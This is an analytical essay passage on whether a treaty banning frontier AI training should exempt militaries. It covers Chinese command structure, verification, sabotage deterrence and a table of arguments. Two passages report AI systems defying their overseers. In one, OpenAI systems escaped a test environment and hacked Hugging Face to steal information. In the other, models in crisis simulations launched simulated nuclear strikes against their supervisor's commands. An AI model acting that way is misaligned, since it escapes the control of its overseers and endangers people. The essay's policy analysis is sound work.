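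Defenders of a treaty can reply that regulators' independence matters less than their competence and outside checks. Their best example is China's civil nuclear industry, where the regulators belong to the Party-led state but are technically capable, and the IAEA inspects some plants. This is a good answer to doubts about regulating AI companies, but it does not help much with the army, because the NPT lets China keep nuclear weapons and the IAEA inspects only civilian facilities that China has offered.

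A civilian AI regulator in China could ask the People's Liberation Army to open a data centre for inspection, but could not order it to. The army belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and takes its orders from the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Most civilian regulators answer to the State Council, China's cabinet, which does not command the army.

Chinese legislation usually follows this division. The cybersecurity law of 2016 leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission, and the data security law of 2021 does the same for military data. If a Chinese ban on frontier training followed this pattern, a short article would probably leave military AI to the commission. The commission could then impose the same ban on the army, a stricter one, or none, and foreigners might never see the rules.

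The division would also cause problems with companies. A Chinese AI company might train a permitted model under the regulator's supervision and do other work for the army in a building the regulator could not enter. The agency that China named under Article IX of the MIRI draft could then truthfully report that it had found no violations.

A treaty could still bind the Chinese army. Xi leads the Party, the state and the army, and an order from him would probably restrain a Chinese general more reliably than an act of Congress restrains an American president. The Chemical Weapons Convention already covers the Chinese army, and China accepts inspections under it. Negotiators could ask China to name a second enforcement agency, under the Central Military Commission, that had to admit international inspectors to military data centres. The United States would need to give some body the same authority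 over the Pentagon. Neither agency would be independent of the leader whose orders it was meant to check, so each country would still depend on inspectors from the other. Under Article X of the MIRI draft, either government could refuse those inspectors entry to an undeclared site.

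## Whether a defence exemption would undo the monopoly

A defence exemption could let an army use existing models, study what they can do, or train new ones. Most people who argue about exemptions have training in mind, and several of their arguments are much weaker against use or study.

A defence exemption that covered AI training would legally end a development monopoly at once, because it would allow a second developer. It is less obvious that the exemption would bring back the dangers the monopoly was supposed to prevent.

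### A danger to its own builder

Alex Sobel, the MP who presented the British bill, writes in The House's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that superintelligence would be "a threat actor in its own right", as dangerous to the country that built it as to any other. If Sobel is right, exempting an army makes no more sense than exempting a company. A defence laboratory would run many tests like the one Sobel describes, in which OpenAI's systems escaped the test environment, reached the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal information they needed.

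One critic of MAGIC goes further and would allow no exceptions, whether for national security, curing cancer or an international body. The critic argues that if the computing limit is so low that exceeding it is certainly safe, every country will want to exceed it for its own important projects. If the limit is high enough that nobody can be sure exceeding it is safe, MAGIC can't safely exceed it either.

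It is consistent to argue that a frontier model is dangerous whoever trains it, but that argument counts against the monopoly as much as against the army. Anyone who supports a monopoly has to believe that it matters who trains the model. Hausenloy and colleagues describe MAGIC, their proposed international monopoly, as safety-focused and highly secure. A defence ministry could say the same of its own laboratory, and armies have far more experience of guarding secrets than a new international body would.

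MAGIC could go slowly because it would have no competitors. A defence laboratory would be under more pressure, because a government sets one up with a competitor in mind. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that officials in a race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be falling behind a rival. Before the first atomic test, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues think people would most likely lose control if they let AI systems take over AI research at full speed.

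So the argument works well against exempt training of anything close to superintelligence, but not against models whose main danger is misuse.

### Fear of the other side's laboratory

If the United States and China both exempted their militaries, each could alarm the other without breaking the ban. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about moratoriums that nobody can verify. They argue that militaries want exactly the abilities a moratorium is supposed to stop, such as hacking, and that each side would keep developing them for fear that the other was doing so in secret.

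A defence exemption can lead even cautious governments to keep training. Suppose a government values the possible outcomes as follows: 10 if both sides stop training, 6 if only it trains, 3 if both train, and 0 if only the other side trains. If it thinks the other side will stop with probability q, then stopping is worth 10q and training is worth 6q + 3(1 − q). Stopping is the better choice only if q is above 3/7, or about 43%. An exemption lowers q without changing these values. If q falls below 43%, the government will train even though it would prefer that both stop.

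Defenders of an exemption can answer that q would be low anyway. A government that signs a strict ban will still suspect its rival of hiding a laboratory, and it might fear an open laboratory of known size less. The Cold War offers some support for this. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that the United States and the Soviet Union used treaties to limit or remove the weapons that made their standoff unstable, while each kept a large arsenal. But this is a precedent for an exemption with a cap and inspections, and the exclusion in the EU's AI Act has neither.

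The two sides would also start unequal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models remain about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. An openly declared American lead would probably not reassure China much.

More efficient training would make these problems worse. In an online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, one commenter asks what would keep both governments in such a deal once they knew a very efficient way to build superintelligence. Each could then build and run it without the other's knowledge. The deal would survive only if each government feared the technology enough to refrain even though the other might not, which takes much more conviction than signing a treaty. Exempt laboratories would be among the most likely places to discover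 such a method.

### What a secret cluster would prove

As Baruch argued in 1946, if only one developer is permitted, dangerous work anywhere else is a clear sign of a violation. A defence exemption would weaken that sign because some of the work done elsewhere could be legal.

Suppose an intelligence agency thinks there is a 10% chance that a treaty partner is cheating by training forbidden models. Of the states that cheat, 90% have a large military cluster (a group of linked AI chips) that satellites can spot. Under a strict ban, only 5% of honest states have one. Out of 1,000 such states, 100 cheat and 90 of those have a visible cluster. Of the 900 honest states, 45 have one. If the agency sees a cluster, the chance that its owner is cheating is

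90 ÷ (90 + 45) ≈ 67%.

Now suppose the treaty lets honest states have military clusters, and 60% of them do. That makes 540 honest clusters, and the chance falls to

90 ÷ (90 + 540) ≈ 14%.

The satellites work as well as before, but the same photograph is now much weaker evidence of cheating. To get back to 67%, the agency would need another piece of evidence that was twelve times as likely to turn up in a cheating state as in an honest one, such as a report from a very good informant.

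Researchers already run into this problem with military AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security, partly because governments often regulate them through unpublished rules, and outsiders cannot tell whether such rules exist.

The 5% is the doubtful number in the example. Honest states already have good reasons to own secret clusters. The White House has approved a secret $9 billion request for chips that American spy agencies need to run the latest models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). Outsiders can learn little about such purchases. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* gives the $81.9 billion total requested for the National Intelligence Program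 but puts the details of the committee's budget recommendations in a classified annex.

If a ban let armies keep running existing models, the share of honest states with clusters would be closer to 60% than 5%, whether or not the armies could also train models. Finding a cluster would therefore be weaker evidence of cheating. Much of that loss comes from permitting use, so critics who blame it all on an exemption for training overstate their case.

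Inspectors could recover some of the evidence by measuring what a cluster does. Satellite photographs were good enough for counting missile silos, but they do not show whether a data centre is training a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that the arms-control agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and other intelligence because the Soviet Union objected to inspections on its territory. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, for example by installing special hardware there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, where inspectors might learn unrelated secrets.

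Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, are less hopeful. Nuclear inspectors could tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring neutrons. No comparable test shows in advance whether an AI system will do harm. The two views are compatible, because measuring how much training a cluster has done is easier than judging how a model will behave. If a treaty capped military training, inspectors would only need to measure training, but if it exempted "safe" military models, they would have to judge how those models will behave.

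### Where the staff and chips would go

Exempt military laboratories could take over the researchers and chips freed up by a ban on private frontier training. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* argues that if governments banned only new data centres, AI companies would put the same money and talent into better algorithms. Its example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that may have cost about $43,000 to train. An equivalent model now costs about $73. An exemption would encourage a similar shift, from private laboratories to military ones.

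The Pentagon is already planning facilities where AI development under a defence exemption could take place. *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* (O'Donnell, 2026) describes secure sites where companies such as OpenAI and xAI would train military versions of their models. Those models would contain classified information, which would give the government a reason to keep inspectors away from them.

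However, an exempt programme might be too small to matter much. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains the deal at the centre of the *AI 2040* scenario, in which the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, track down existing ones and move them to data centres that both can audit. The forecasters expect the two governments to find 98.5% of all chips. They calculate that if one side hid the remaining 1.5% and used them to build the most dangerous military AI it could, it would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

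That estimate is less reassuring about an exempt programme than about a hidden one, because a hidden programme has to stay small, while an exempt one can recruit openly and ask for a larger budget every year. Under the *AI 2040* deal, companies also keep training better models under supervision, so the hidden programme has to catch up with models that keep improving. Under a complete halt like the one in the MIRI draft, nobody else would advance, and even a slow exempt laboratory would eventually have the best models in the world.

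A body like MAGIC could stay ahead of the exempt military laboratories only if its members gave it many more chips than they gave their own armies. It would also have to keep developing AI when it was unsure that the next step was safe, because stopping would let an army overtake it. Losing the power to stop is probably the most damaging effect an exemption could have, since that power was the main reason for having a monopoly.

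### Reasons to exempt the armed forces

The military case for an exemption is that an army without frontier models might one day face an enemy that has them, because some states may never sign the treaty, or may sign it and cheat.

Under Finke's scheme, members would not need a standing exemption to deal with outsiders, because they could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest builders have completed a frontier data centre in around four months, so members that gave notice as soon as an outsider acquired the chips could be free of the limit by the time it was ready to train. A withdrawal is also public, unlike much of what an exempt laboratory does. However, the scheme depends on members noticing the outsider's chips early, and four months would give the remaining members little time to prepare if the withdrawing state was itself the threat.

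A second reason is that people who have trained frontier models are more likely to recognise a disguised training run. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes that a national project have separate teams to track adversaries' progress and to develop ways of verifying treaties. But an international monopoly would have the same expertise and could lend its staff to the inspectors. The argument is stronger under a complete halt, because states that complied would gradually lose skills that a cheating state was still practising.

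Armies also want an exemption as insurance, because treaties don't always last. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, and *Introducing Plan A* points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If a ban on frontier AI collapsed, a government that had closed its laboratory would start behind one that had kept going. An exempt laboratory would protect a government from that. But if both sides had one, the new race would begin with more dangerous models than the old race had reached, and with less time to make them safe.

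*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes another form of insurance, which is to make progress reversible. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the computing capacity that the other had built under it. It could use remote switches or attack data centres in third countries, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. Generals seem unlikely to agree to this for military computers, though it might work for civilian ones.

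The most serious argument for an exemption is that no great power would join without one. Finke expects a state left with too little sovereignty to be more likely to break the agreement. Campaigners for a ban, such as Miotti, answer that the danger is reason enough to join. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders know that nobody would win.

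North Korea did build nuclear weapons, though. A government can fear a catastrophe and still want to be able to threaten one, so a shared fear of superintelligence may not be enough to make militaries give up everything that leads towards it.

A treaty with military exemptions could still be worth having if the only alternative were no treaty. It would close the private frontier laboratories and keep most countries from starting their own, perhaps leaving only an American and a Chinese programme besides the international one. This would resemble the NPT, which lets five states have nuclear weapons. The treaty would help against terrorists and careless companies, but much less against a loss of control over AI. It might even increase that risk if the surviving national programmes were more secret than the companies they replaced.

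### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect fear of sabotage to restrain states more than any treaty would. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to dominate its rivals through AI, or seemed likely to lose control of it, the rivals would disable its project. Their example of an escalation ladder has five rungs:

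1. Spies read the developers' messages and learn about their staff and facilities.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training. The developers may mistake this for an ordinary bug.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre or its power supply.
4. Missiles hit the data centre or its power plant.
5. The attacker strikes many data centres or threatens targets unrelated to AI.

A state could try to protect its data centre by building it underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and that the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars. They too reject a monopoly, but their objections are to an American Manhattan Project, which they think China would attack before it succeeded. Their only comment on an international consortium modelled on the Baruch Plan is that it has attracted less interest from policymakers.

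If states would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, the wording of a defence exemption matters less than it seems. They would respond to what an exempt laboratory was building, so they would tolerate one that ran logistics software but wreck one that came close to superintelligence.

But a saboteur has to know which cluster to attack. In the invented example, an agency that attacked every military cluster it saw would hit an honest state one time in three under the strict ban, and six times in seven under the exemption. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the general problem, and want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections so that nobody has to rely on spies alone. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections, reading secret code on site and reporting only whether the facility was creating dangerous new models. Excluding all military sites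 from inspection would therefore weaken deterrence as well as the treaty. MIRI also thinks states that grasp the danger may attack first, and presents its draft agreement as a way to avoid such a war.

Fujimoto and Benz treat MAIM as an example of military arms control, although it requires no treaty. They doubt that arms control is ready for frontier AI, because companies lead its development, research needs less physical infrastructure than nuclear weapons do, and the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. They suggest that it may be too early for agreed limits, and recommend that in the meantime states share information about their military AI research. If states also declared the location and purpose of their military clusters, the risk of an attack on an honest state would probably fall, even before anyone agreed to a ban.

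### Using, studying and training

Here "studying" means testing models that already exist. A ministry that builds a dangerous model to study it, much as the American agencies did with germ weapons, is training a model, and its purpose makes little difference. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each argument matters for each kind of exemption.

| Argument | Using existing models | Studying existing models | Training new models |
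|---|---|---|---|
| **Against:** danger to the builder | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
| **Against:** rivals' fear | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| **Against:** lost evidence | Strong | Weak at one declared site | Strong |
| **Against:** movement of staff and chips | Moderate, mainly chips | Weak | Strong |
| **For:** defence | Strong | Moderate | Strong only against an enemy with better models |
| **For:** expertise to inspect | Weak | Strong | Moderate |
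| **For:** insurance | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| **For:** winning over great powers | Strong | Moderate | Strong |

Study is the easiest activity to permit because it needs few chips and a state could do all of it at one declared site, like the capped facility modelled on the chemical treaty. It would also give inspectors most of the expertise they need. The main risk is an escape during testing, as in the OpenAI incident.

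Letting an army use existing models would meet much of its everyday need, including defending its networks. Using these models also has dangers. Fujimoto and Benz cite an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises, and all five tended to escalate. In a later experiment with 12 newer models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. These dangers are good reasons to regulate military use, but a monopoly on training would not remove them, since the models already exist.

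Chips bought to run AI models can also train them, which is the bigger problem for the monopoly. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100-equivalent, half of the spy agencies' $9 billion would buy about 144,000 chips. At the speed they assume for military data centres, that many chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in about eight days. *Plan A*, the *AI 2040* team's list of suggested further research, reports that the researcher Tom Davidson calls such permitted computing capacity "dry tinder", because developers could quickly redirect it if the agreement broke down.

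Engineers might be able to partly separate running AI models from training them. Hendrycks and colleagues propose software built into chips that would block unauthorised training and let each chip connect only to an approved list of others, though they do not expect it to be perfectly secure. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes data centres built only for running models, with strict internal partitions and one-way data links, and argues that governments could build them now. These centres seem well suited to permitted military use. But RAND designed them to keep out hostile states, and a treaty would have to let inspectors from those states check them.

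The wording of a use exemption would also have to deal with updates. An army that uses a model will want to adapt it, as the Pentagon plans to do by training on classified data. Small adaptations are fairly harmless, but with enough computing an "update" can produce a much more capable model. The MIRI draft's separate limit on further training deals with this. Without such a limit, a use exemption would let an army carry out a frontier training run by classifying it as maintenance.
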